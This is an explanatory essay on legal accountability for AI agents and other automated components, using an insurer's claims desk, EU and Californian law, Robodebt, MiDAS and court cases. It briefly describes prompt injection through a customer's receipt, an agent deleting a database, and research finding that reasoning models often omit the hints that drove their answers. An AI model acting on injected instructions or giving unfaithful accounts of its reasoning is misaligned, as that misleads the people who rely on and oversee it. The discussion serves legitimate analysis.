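The Commission does treat agents differently in one area. Article 50 of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. If the insurer built the document reader itself, the insurer is the provider.

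The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set four conditions for the duty. The program must be an AI system, its provider must intend it to interact, the interaction must be direct, and it must be with a human being. The duty does not apply where almost nobody could doubt that they are dealing with AI. The Commission's examples of this exception include an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI, so the insurer would not normally need a notice for its claims officer.

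Article 50 requires only that people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission adds two requirements for agents. An agent must disclose on whose behalf it is acting, as well as the fact that it is AI. And if the provider can't reliably tell beforehand whether the agent will deal with people, the provider must design it to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. Conventus Law, writing about the draft guidelines, called the second requirement a meaningful expansion from cases where contact is certain to cases where it is plausible.

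The document reader on the claims desk only reads files and fills in a form, so it has nobody to inform. Suppose the insurer gives it a tool for sending email, so that it can ask the hospital what "02/03" means. Whether the hospital's clerk must learn that a machine is asking depends on how the question arrives:

| How the insurer asks | Disclosure under Article 50(1) |
|---|---|
| The agent emails the clerk | Yes, including that it acts for the insurer |
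| A fixed rule sends a standard email whenever a date is ambiguous | No, because a fixed rule is not an AI system |
| The agent drafts the email, and the claims officer properly reviews and sends it | No, because the clerk is dealing with the officer |
| The agent queries the hospital's computer, and no person is meant to see the exchange | No, because there is no person to inform |

Lawyers disagreed about the first row only a few months earlier. In April 2026 Hacker and Holweg thought that an agent that fails to book a table online and emails the restaurant instead need not identify itself, because the restaurant's staff read its output without interacting with the system. The Commission's July guidelines suggest that it should. They treat email as a means of interaction, count a single exchange as enough and give a label at the top of an agent's email as an example of proper disclosure.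 The guidelines are not binding either, but an insurer would be rash to ignore them. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The purpose of the duty explains most of the table. People who know they are dealing with AI can decide how far to trust it, and if they know whom an agent represents, they also know whose authority it claims. Such a notice serves no purpose when two computers exchange records. The exemption for fixed rules is harder to justify, since the clerk might receive the same sentence from the agent and from the rule, and has as much reason to ask who sent it. But a standard email can't hold a conversation, so the clerk is less likely to mistake its sender for a colleague at the insurer.

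The Commission thinks that a single prominent notice is usually enough, but that reminders are likely to be necessary in settings where people are more easily misled, including insurance and complaints handling.

### Laws that look at the effect

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers some components that the AI Act leaves out. Suppose another customer's cover also began on 10 February, and the same hospital writes the date of illness as "03/02", meaning 2 March. The agent enters 3 February, the validator rejects the form, and the insurer refuses a valid claim without anybody looking at it.

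Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions of this kind. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), it applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person significantly. Refusing to pay for hospital treatment very probably meets these conditions. The validator, which is outside the AI Act, issued the refusal. The result would be the same if an ordinary text-extraction program had misread the date.

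An insurer may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the customer has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the customer contest the decision and have a person review it. The date of an illness is also health data, for which the GDPR generally requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The insurer could avoid most of these requirements by letting the validator accept claims on its own but sending every rejection to the claims officer, if the officer had time to consider them.

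Sometimes one company computes a score and another acts on it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, the German credit agency of that name estimated how likely people were to repay a loan, and banks used the estimate when deciding whether to lend. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

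The Court reached this result because a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to a passage quoted in *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters. It also reasoned that counting the score only as preparation for the bank's decision would leave a gap in people's legal protection, as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports. The Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects, as the law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*.

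The insurer's fraud score could become a decision in the same way. The classifier flags 30 claims in every 1,000, most of them honest. If the officer investigates each one and pays the honest customers, the score only starts an inquiry. But 30 reviews would take ten hours, and an officer with one hour a day might start refusing flagged claims almost automatically. If an outside supplier computed the score, the reasoning in SCHUFA could then make the supplier responsible for an automated decision. This would be true whether the score came from logistic regression or a neural network.

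The Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, described the proposal as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal is separate from the amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July. A compromise draft that circulated among national governments in February 2026 appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), which welcomed the move. The article therefore looks likely to keep its present structure.

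The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2026, define automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A spreadsheet is exempt unless it replaces a human decision. The AI Act's definition, by contrast, excludes ordinary spreadsheets however people use them.

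A business that uses such technology for a "significant decision" must notify people beforehand, explain the decision if they ask and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Significant decisions are those about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. An earlier draft also listed insurance, but the agency removed it, so a refused travel claim would probably not count. Under the regulations as adopted, businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A law that ignores how a component works must still specify which of its effects matter, and those choices can be surprising too.

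### Neutral rules or rules for agents

Hacker and Holweg examine whether the EU should add a category for widely used agents on which other companies build their own products. The main argument in favour is that dealing with a risk once, where it starts, is more efficient than dealing with it at every company that uses the agent. They also point out that a harness can introduce risks through the tools it offers and the limits it sets, and that the rules for general-purpose models don't cover these risks. Some agents run on models too small to fall under those rules. Some risky uses are also missing from the high-risk list. Their example is a coding agent that writes and installs security updates on laptops around the world.

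Hacker and Holweg argue instead that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, which the Act already regulates, and that an agent mainly directs abilities the model already has. They also think that agents' risks are not substantially different from those of other AI systems, although providers will need to do more to show that an agent is trustworthy.

This may understate one difference. An agent reads documents from strangers and can act on them, so instructions hidden in a customer's receipt could lead it to change a form. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* objects that the Act names only older attacks, such as tampering with training data, and that agent providers face only general cybersecurity requirements.

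Another gap is that high-risk status depends on the purpose the provider intended for a system, and a general agent has no single purpose. Suppose the insurer buys a general document-reading agent and uses it to set prices for health insurance, which is on the high-risk list. In Hacker and Holweg's view, the agent was not high-risk when the supplier sold it, and the insurer becomes the provider of a high-risk system by changing its purpose. The insurer would then have duties concerning training data that only the model's maker has seen. The Act requires the maker to give firms that build on its model information to help them meet such duties, but a separate duty to cooperate with new providers does not apply to it. Hacker and Holweg think the insurer would find it almost impossible to comply. The Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 would put more of the burden on the supplier. According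 to Mayer Brown, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses would be treated as intending those uses.

This difficulty comes from the language model's generality rather than the work loop. A chatbot without tools raises it too, whereas the insurer's solver could not price health policies unless someone gave it a new problem to solve. A special category for agents would therefore be too narrow to fix the difficulty, and it would not help the customer whose valid claim the validator refused. For decisions about people, rules like Article 22 are the better model because they apply to any component that can refuse a claim.

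The case for agent-specific rules is stronger where the problem arises because nobody can list an agent's actions in advance. The Commission's disclosure rule is a sensible example, since an agent, unlike a fixed email script, may not have a known set of recipients. Some of these problems may need engineering more than legislation. Desai and Riedl (2026) ask how computer science could solve the issues that the law of human agents raises, rather than subjecting software to rules made for people.

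Nannini and colleagues think an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects, and hardly at all on its internal design. They advise providers to start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The insurer could usefully make the same list for all four programs on its claims desk. The agent's entry would now include writing to hospitals, and the validator's would include refusing claims.

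## Who is accountable when a component errs

Listing what each program can do does not settle who is accountable when one makes a mistake. People also use several terms for accountability, and claim A looks different under each.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which can be a superior, a court, an auditor or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, ranging from a fine to the embarrassment of explaining itself on television. Publishing information does not by itself make an organisation accountable, because nobody in particular has to examine the information.

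Causing an error is different from being accountable for it. The hospital's ambiguous date and the agent's reading of it both helped cause the €4,800 payment, but a cause need not be able to explain anything. Blame is the judgement that someone acted badly and deserves reproach. Liability is a legal duty to pay or put things right. Someone can be accountable without being to blame or liable. For example, the insurer's claims manager might have to explain claim A to the board, turn out to have acted sensibly, and owe nothing.

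### The argument for a gap

Some people think that agents break the link between mistakes and the people who answer for them. Their argument runs like this:

1. People answer only for what they could foresee or control.
2. The author of a fixed component could foresee its outputs.
3. Nobody foresaw the agent's step.
4. So agents, and only agents, can make mistakes for which nobody can fairly answer.

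*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave this problem its name. Responsibility for a machine is usually divided between its manufacturer and its operator. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down the house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. A machine that keeps learning while in use has no fixed specification, so neither party has the control that responsibility requires.

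*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) gives three reasons for thinking that current agents make this worse. No single person controls every link between an agent's design and its effects, agents act faster than people can intervene, and the law developed around human decisions made one after another. The first two also apply to plenty of older software. For instance, nobody at the insurer could intervene between the validator's acceptance and an automatic payment.

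### Answering without foresight

People are often accountable for things they could not foresee. If an employee crashes a delivery van through careless driving, the employer usually has to pay, even if it chose and trained the driver well. In many legal systems, the owner of a dangerous animal also has to pay for injuries it causes, whether or not the owner could have predicted the attack.

Organisations similarly answer for decisions that nobody can trace to one person. Bovens calls this difficulty of tracing decisions "the problem of many hands". Many people shape a policy, and some of them leave before anyone notices that it doesn't work. Courts and regulators often hold the organisation itself to account without first finding the individual at fault. Another approach starts with the person at the top, who can then question the managers below. A forum could also hold any one member of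 the organisation accountable for everything, which is quick but usually unfair. Bovens considers it morally better to judge each person by their own contribution. A lack of foresight matters most under this last approach.

Defenders of the gap can reply that rules about employers and animals only determine who pays, not whether anyone deserves blame, which requires foresight. This reply is fair, but it narrows the conclusion from a gap in accountability to a gap in blame, and gaps in blame are not new. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars with a 20-minute signal delay and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost, as it does for other accidents, through taxes and insurance.

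An employer normally pays for harm an employee causes only if the employee did something wrong, and a program can't be careless in the legal sense. Where the law requires a wrongful act by somebody, replacing a clerk with a program may leave no such act, and some victims are left without a legal claim. Contracts are mostly unaffected, because an insurer that refuses a valid claim has broken its promise to the customer whether a clerk or a program misread the date.

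### Robodebt and MiDAS

Another assumption in the argument is that fixed components are a safe choice because their developers know what they will do. Two government systems that contained no language model are test cases for this assumption.

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and tried to recover welfare overpayments dating back to 2010–11. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, APRA, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". This spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the method effectively assumed stable earnings throughout the year, which is unlikely for students and others without standard full-time work.

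Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. A student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and correctly claims the benefit for the other half.

```
income for the year        13 × A$1,000            = A$13,000
average per fortnight      A$13,000 / 26           = A$500
supposed overpayment       0.5 × (A$500 − A$100)   = A$200 a fortnight
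supposed debt              13 × A$200              = A$2,600
```

The student owes nothing, and the arithmetic contains no slip. The rule itself is wrong for anyone whose income varies.

*Accountability and justice* estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government later put the number of victims at more than 500,000. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts based only on averaging until November 2019. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts that involved averaging.

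MiDAS, the unemployment benefit system that Michigan introduced in October 2013, looked for fraud by comparing what claimants and employers had reported. In some cases it also spread earnings evenly over a period. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If no answer came in time, the system could record fraud without any person reviewing the case. The penalty was up to four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. When the state reviewed 22,427 of these automatic findings, it reversed 93% of them. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed the people affected to seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay US$20 million.

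These cases partly support the assumption about fixed components, because anyone who worked through an example like the student's could have seen what averaging would do. The preface to the report of the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into Robodebt, is reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) and calls the method "patently unreliable" when used without other evidence. But the argument for a gap also requires that someone answer for foreseeable errors, and in these cases nobody did for years.

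The findings about individuals came very late. In July 2023 the Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which published its conclusions on 11 March 2026, according to its *Monthly update March 2026*. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not. One of the two had intentionally misled officials of another department who were preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015. In 2017 the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The NACC referred neither to prosecutors, because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

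Both findings concern what officials told other officials, not whether they wrote or approved the formula itself. Among its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed letting the authorities inquire into the conduct of former agency heads and discipline former staff. It also recommended creating a body to audit automated decisions and having departments make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. In Bovens's terms, the actors, their conduct and a formula anyone could check were all present, but the forums lacked information or power.

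A simpler problem with the assumption is that a programmer can know a rule without foreseeing everything it will do with real input. Whoever wrote the travel insurer's validator knew exactly what it would do with any date, but did not know that it would receive a wrong one. The programmer of drat-trim, the proof checker that read "010" as 8, presumably did not foresee that output either.

Investigators could open the Robodebt formula and point to the faulty step. That gives some support to a defender who might say that Robodebt was a scandal because people could have known better, whereas with an agent there is nothing for them to have known. Matthias makes a similar contrast between programs whose rules people can inspect and correct, and neural networks, whose stored numbers they can't interpret directly. But that contrast is between written rules and learned ones, so a neural fraud classifier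 belongs with the agent.

### Foreseeing a kind of error

Nobody foresaw the date of 2 March on claim A, but the law rarely requires such exact foresight. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while two boys were exploring, and the explosion badly burned one of them. Nobody could have predicted an explosion, but the House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because a burn was a foreseeable kind of injury. The insurer could also have foreseen that a program reading hospital letters would sometimes confuse the day and the month.

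Matthias anticipates this reply in a footnote, arguing that even if we know that 97% of self-adjusting elevators work within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. That seems right about a particular error, such as stranding an executive on the 34th floor before an important meeting. But the figure is very relevant to whether someone should have installed the elevator, and people can answer for that decision. Matthias partly accepts this, allowing in another footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings.

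The defenders have a stronger argument when an agent has many tools, because nobody could list in advance every kind of mistake it might make. The insurer's document reader can do little wrong beyond entering a wrong value, leaving one out or skipping a document. If it could also send email and change customer accounts, it might send a medical letter to a stranger or promise a payment that the policy doesn't cover.

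Medsker and Virmani think that agents create a serious problem, but they have a good answer to the question of who is accountable. If an agent deletes a company's live database, it does so after people have defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. Calling the agent "autonomous" can hide those choices, because engineers mean only that it runs without instructions at each step, while philosophers use the word for a moral capacity that no current system has. An insurer doesn't need to predict a particular transfer to know that a program with access to its bank account might send money to the wrong person. These choices and the foreseeable risk are enough for someone to owe an explanation, but not always enough for blame, because a person can set sensible permissions and test the agent carefully, and it can still err in a way they didn't expect.

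Classifiers, which are not agents, can also behave in ways nobody foresaw. One of Matthias's examples from 2004 is a classifier that learned to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images, for use where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this led to more false alarms. When it tells a healthy patient that they have cancer, nobody foresaw that particular result. If learning opens a gap in responsibility, the gap is at least two decades old and also applies to the insurer's fraud classifier.

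It is harder to blame an individual for a single output when nobody wrote the rule behind it, and harder still when nobody could list the kinds of output beforehand. But the argument does not show that agents are the only components that escape responsibility.

### How the law attributes automated acts

Contract law treats a program's act as the act of whoever uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that 49 US states have adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as any program that acts or responds without a person's review, which includes both rule validators and language-model agents. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew its terms. The official commentary regards the program as a tool and generally makes its user responsible for the results. The commentary also notes that programs might one day learn to act autonomously,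 and it leaves courts to interpret the definition in that light.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national laws. The parties to a contract can agree how to attribute the acts of an automated system. If they haven't, an act is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. The model law also offers an exception under which the other party can't rely on an act that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. If the insurer's agent offered €480,000 to settle a claim for €4,800, the customer probably couldn't hold the insurer to the offer. The exception isn't limited to agents, but it may be needed more often for unpredictable programs.

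*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how little the type of component can matter. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site correctly stated that the reduction could not be claimed after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's information accurate. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

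Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal didn't need any to decide the case. The result would have been the same for a language model, a fixed script or an ordinary web page.

### When the law asks what somebody knew

Some legal rules depend on a state of mind, such as knowledge, intention or belief. The kind of component matters much more for these rules than for others, because a court must identify a person whose state of mind is legally relevant.

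Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automatic program. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut off the supply of outside market prices. As a result, Quoine's system forced some customers to buy ether, a cryptocurrency, when almost nobody was selling. B2C2's program lacked market data, so it sold them ether at its built-in fallback price of about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

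Quoine argued that the buyers were mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew it, which could make the contracts void under the relevant rule. But no person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The program was deterministic and did only what its programmer had written, so the majority of the court asked what the programmer, Maxime Boonen, had known and intended between writing the program and the trades. Quoine lost because Boonen had set the fallback price as a precaution, without expecting that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it or planning to exploit such a buyer.

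One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked whether an honest and reasonable trader who learned of the trades would at once have recognised a fundamental error. This test doesn't require anyone to have thought about the price in advance.

If a language-model agent had picked the price of 10 bitcoin, the majority's method would be hard to apply, because no programmer would have chosen the figure and the person who wrote the agent's instructions might never have considered missing data. The judge who first heard the case expressly left open how the law should treat artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own. A court could look at what the agent's user knew or use Mance's test, but the two approaches might give different answers.

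The pricing programs that learned to keep prices high raise the same difficulty without a language model. Competition law often requires an agreement or at least some coordination between firms, but the staff of these firms may not have intended any. For rules about states of mind, then, the important difference is between behaviour that a person wrote and behaviour that a program learned. Language-model agents and these pricing programs both belong in the learned category.

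Claim A could raise such a question too. The insurer may want its €4,800 back from the customer, who was honest but had no right to the money. English law generally allows a payer to recover money paid by mistake, but it is unclear who made the mistake when nobody at the insurer had read the claim or believed anything about it. A court might find the mistake in the staff's general belief that the desk pays only valid claims. The insurer's case is easier under German law, because a payer can normally recover money it did not owe unless it knew at the time that it owed nothing.

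### A theorem about feedback loops

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim to prove in *The Accountability Horizon* that some combinations of people and programs leave responsibility that nobody can bear. Their theorem concerns loops in which people and programs influence one another, for example when a program recommends an action, a person responds, and the program adapts to the response.

The paper divides responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, which must satisfy four axioms. A participant can have a share only if it had some causal effect on the outcome (attributability). Its share can't exceed the probability with which it could predict the outcome from its own action and information (foreseeability). At least one share must exceed some minimum, so that responsibility isn't split entirely into tiny shares (non-vacuity). And the shares must add up to 1 (completeness).

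The theorem also needs a measure of how independent a program is. Tibebu and Shemtaga define four autonomy scores, for beliefs, actions, goals and communication, but only the first two enter the theorem:

```
epistemic autonomy = 1 − (information shared with the supervisor's beliefs)
                         / (total uncertainty in the program's beliefs)

executive autonomy = 1 − P(the action is one the supervisor would approve)

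compound autonomy  = epistemic autonomy × executive autonomy
```

Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy among the programs that take part in loops with people, and let |C_min| be the number of participants in the smallest such loop. The central step is that nobody in the loop can predict certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ, because part of what the programs do is hidden from everyone else. These are outcomes that only participants in the loop affect, so nobody outside it can take a share. The rest follows quickly:

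```
each share                  ≤ 1 − Λ
all shares together         ≤ |C_min| × (1 − Λ)
completeness requires     1 ≤ |C_min| × (1 − Λ)
which means               Λ ≤ 1 − 1/|C_min|
```

Above that threshold, some responsibility is left over. One of the paper's examples has ten traders and compliance officers and eight trading programs. The smallest loop has three participants, so the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667.

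| Lowest compound autonomy | Largest possible share | Most that three can bear | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.621 | 0.379 | 1.137 | None |
| 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.900 | 10% |
| 0.867 | 0.133 | 0.399 | 60% |

Tibebu and Shemtaga chose these scores as an illustration and did not measure a real trading firm. They also ran 3,000 randomly generated systems, which they acknowledge checks only whether the model is consistent with itself.

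Although the paper is about "agentic" AI, its definition of an artificial agent explicitly includes deterministic systems with fixed rules. To see whether the insurer's fraud classifier could cross the threshold, suppose the insurer retrains it each night on the claims officer's decisions, and the officer sees its flags the next morning. The loop has two participants, so the threshold is 0.5. With two possible outputs, an output counts as approved if the officer would choose it with a probability above one in four. Even if the classifier's epistemic autonomy were 0.9, its executive autonomy would have to exceed 0.56. The officer would then have to be unlikely to choose most of its outputs, and the insurer would surely scrap such a classifier.

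A learned pricing program could cross the threshold more easily. With 15 possible prices, the approval level falls to one in 30. If the manager would hardly ever choose 80% of the prices the program set, and the program's epistemic autonomy were 0.7, its compound autonomy would be 0.56, which is above the threshold for a loop with one manager. An agent that mostly does what its supervisor would have approved would stay well below that threshold. So the threshold doesn't separate agents from other components, even under the theorem's own definitions.

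### Problems with the theorem

The central step fails when there are only two types of outcome, such as a good trade and a bad one. Any participant's probabilities for the two must add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. If only the people and programs in the loop affect whether a trade is good, the same is true of whether it is bad, so the step should apply to both. It would then put both probabilities below 0.5 whenever Λ is above 0.5, which is impossible. The threshold is never below 0.5, so with two outcome types the step fails everywhere the theorem is supposed to apply. The step fails because people can predict an outcome just from knowing that it is common, however little they understand the program. An intermediate formula in the paper's appendix includes how often the outcome normally happens, but the final bound omits it.

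Rare outcomes cause the opposite problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a legitimate division of responsibility always exists below the threshold, but their proof assumes that the participants' probabilities of predicting the outcome add up to at least 1. If three people operate a simple machine that injures one patient in 100, each could predict an injury with a probability of 0.01, so their shares can total at most 0.03. Under these axioms, nobody could bear the other 97% of the responsibility, even though the machine has no autonomy.

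The foreseeability axiom creates this gap by limiting responsibility to the probability of the outcome. In ordinary judgement, a driver who runs a red light may have only a 2% chance of hitting someone but can be fully responsible if it happens. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite the idea that liability should match the probability that a defendant caused a harm. That probability is judged after the event and is quite different from the probability, beforehand, that the harm would occur.

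The model also leaves out the parties that usually bear responsibility. A person outside the loop has no causal effect on the outcomes in question, so the attributability axiom gives that person no share of responsibility. But a manager outside the loop may have connected the programs and set their permissions, and the company that employs everyone is not a participant in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. They also suggest assigning responsibility to groups, and note that courts can already hold several defendants liable together.

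Feedback loops can still do harm, since it can be hard to work out who influenced whom when a program adapts to the people who check it. But the theorem doesn't establish a point beyond which accountability is impossible. It also wouldn't apply to claim A, because nobody's response at the claims desk came back to the agent.

### Programs that give accounts

Most proposals hold people accountable for what programs do. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) instead consider what a program would need in order to take part in accountability itself. They write about software agents in the older, broader sense. An accountable agent would recognise when it owes an account, give one, demand accounts from others and use the exchange to improve.

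The stages of this exchange come from research on public administration. The program reports what it did, then the other party asks questions, hears its justification and reaches a judgement. The result can be a sanction, a correction, compensation or a change that prevents a repeat. On the claims desk, the payment program might query the document reader about why the form says 2 March. The document reader could report that the letter says "02/03" and that it read the first number as the day. The payment program could then stop the payment and require both possible dates next time.

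An agent suits this role better than a validator, which can report which condition failed but can't answer an unexpected question. The agent's answer might be wrong, however, and checking it requires a record of what the agent did. Cranefield and Oren also expect a rational agent to devote more effort to goals for which it might face sanctions. That would hold for a program designed to weigh sanctions, but it isn't clear that a typical language-model agent weighs them.

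The insurer can take a tool away from its document reader or replace the reader, which may be a consequence of a sort, but it can't recover €4,800 from the reader. Explanations generated by programs can help people find and repair a fault, but the board would still want an explanation from the claims manager.

### Who answers for claim A

The insurer is accountable for the error in claim A, and it also lost the money. Its board can question the chief executive, who can question the claims manager. They would want to know who had the agent enter a full date instead of copying the hospital's characters, who tested it on ambiguous dates, and who decided that a €4,800 claim could be paid without a person seeing it. People made all of these decisions, although no person chose the date 2 March.

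Whether anyone deserves blame depends on what they knew. The manager would deserve it if they had already seen the agent confuse the day and the month and did nothing. If the insurer had tested the agent on a thousand letters, including many with ambiguous dates, and found no errors, there might be nobody to blame. The claims officer never saw the claim and had no control over the outcome. The hospital wrote the date in its usual way and probably had no duty to the insurer to use a particular format. The agent's supplier might have to pay if its contract promised a certain accuracy, but so might a supplier of ordinary text-extraction software.

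If such software had made the same mistake because of a day-first setting, the board could also question the programmer or administrator who chose that setting. With the agent, the nearest equivalent is whoever wrote its instructions without specifying the date format. The board's other questions would be the same in both cases.

The customer whose valid claim the insurer refused after the same kind of misreading is in a simpler position, because they can demand payment under the policy without showing which component made the mistake or that anyone at the insurer could have foreseen it.

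## What each component leaves behind for an investigation

Unlike that customer, the insurer needs to know which component went wrong to decide whether to change the agent, the rules or the officer's workload. The evidence it finds will depend on what it stored and on how each component reaches its output.

### Rule traces

The rule validator's record is the easiest to read. For claim A it could be a single line:

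```
illness 2 March >= start of cover 10 February: true, so accept
```

The validator used nothing else, so this line explains its output completely. It does not show where 2 March came from.

The way a programmer writes a rule affects how much an investigator can learn from the record. The policy language Cedar returns each decision with a list of the policies that determined it. If a "forbid" policy blocks a payment, the list includes that policy. If the insurer's "permit" policy doesn't apply to a payment, Cedar would return a refusal and an empty list. An insurer that wants a reason for every refusal would do better to write its conditions as "forbid" policies.

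### Solutions, proofs and conflicts

A solver leaves its list and sometimes a proof that no better list exists, and a separate program can check both. To learn why the solver left out claim A, the insurer can require A to be on the list and run the solver again. The best total then falls from €3,000 to €576.

When no solution exists, many solvers can return a minimal set of conflicting constraints, which means that dropping any one of them removes the conflict. Suppose the claims manager reacts to claim A by demanding that the officer review A, B and C in the same 60 minutes. The solver might return this set:

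```
review A (40 minutes)
review B (35 minutes)
at most 60 minutes in total
```

The set is correct, but it isn't the only one. Claims A and C need 65 minutes, so they also conflict with the limit. A manager who saw only the first set might drop B and then find that the problem still has no solution.

### Crediting a score to its inputs

The insurer can rerun its fraud classifier on the stored form and get 0.12 again. With two features and published weights, the formula is enough to explain the score. For larger classifiers, people use feature attribution, a family of methods that divide a score among the inputs.

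The division depends on a choice that is easy to overlook, namely what the method compares the claim with. Here is the contribution of claim A's amount to the classifier's raw score z:

```
compared with a claim for €0:       0.25 × (4.8 − 0) = +1.2
compared with a claim for €6,000:   0.25 × (4.8 − 6) = −0.3
```

The amount raises the score in the first comparison and lowers it in the second, and both calculations are correct. An insurer that chooses the comparison after a complaint can pick the answer it prefers, so it should choose the comparison before any complaint.

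*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six attribution methods on four real datasets and found that they often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median rank correlations in this research were below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order. The 2026 paper argues that many such disagreements are unsurprising because the methods compute different quantities. A disagreement points to a fault in a method only if everything else, including the comparison, is the same.

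### The agent's log

The agent leaves the longest record. Its harness can store the instructions, every tool request and every result. Ordinary code writes this part of the record, so its accuracy does not depend on what the model writes about itself. For claim A, the log has "02/03" in the result of turn 3 and "2 March" in the request of turn 4. A person who knows what to look for could find the error in a few minutes.

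*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts agents, which can fail silently, with traditional programs, which raise an error at the point of failure. That contrast holds for crashes, but a traditional program can also give a wrong answer without raising an error, as the validator did when it accepted claim A.

The log may also contain reasons in plain language, because many models write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose turn 4 includes the sentence "The bill is in euros, so the day comes first." No other program on the desk produces anything like this. But the model produced the sentence the same way it produced the date, and the date may not have depended on it. An explanation that someone requests a week later is even weaker evidence, because the model kept nothing from the original run and can only write a plausible new text based on the log.

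### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what actually led to the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested two models for this by asking them the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were deliberately wrong. According to the summary *Reasoning for No Reason*, there were six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

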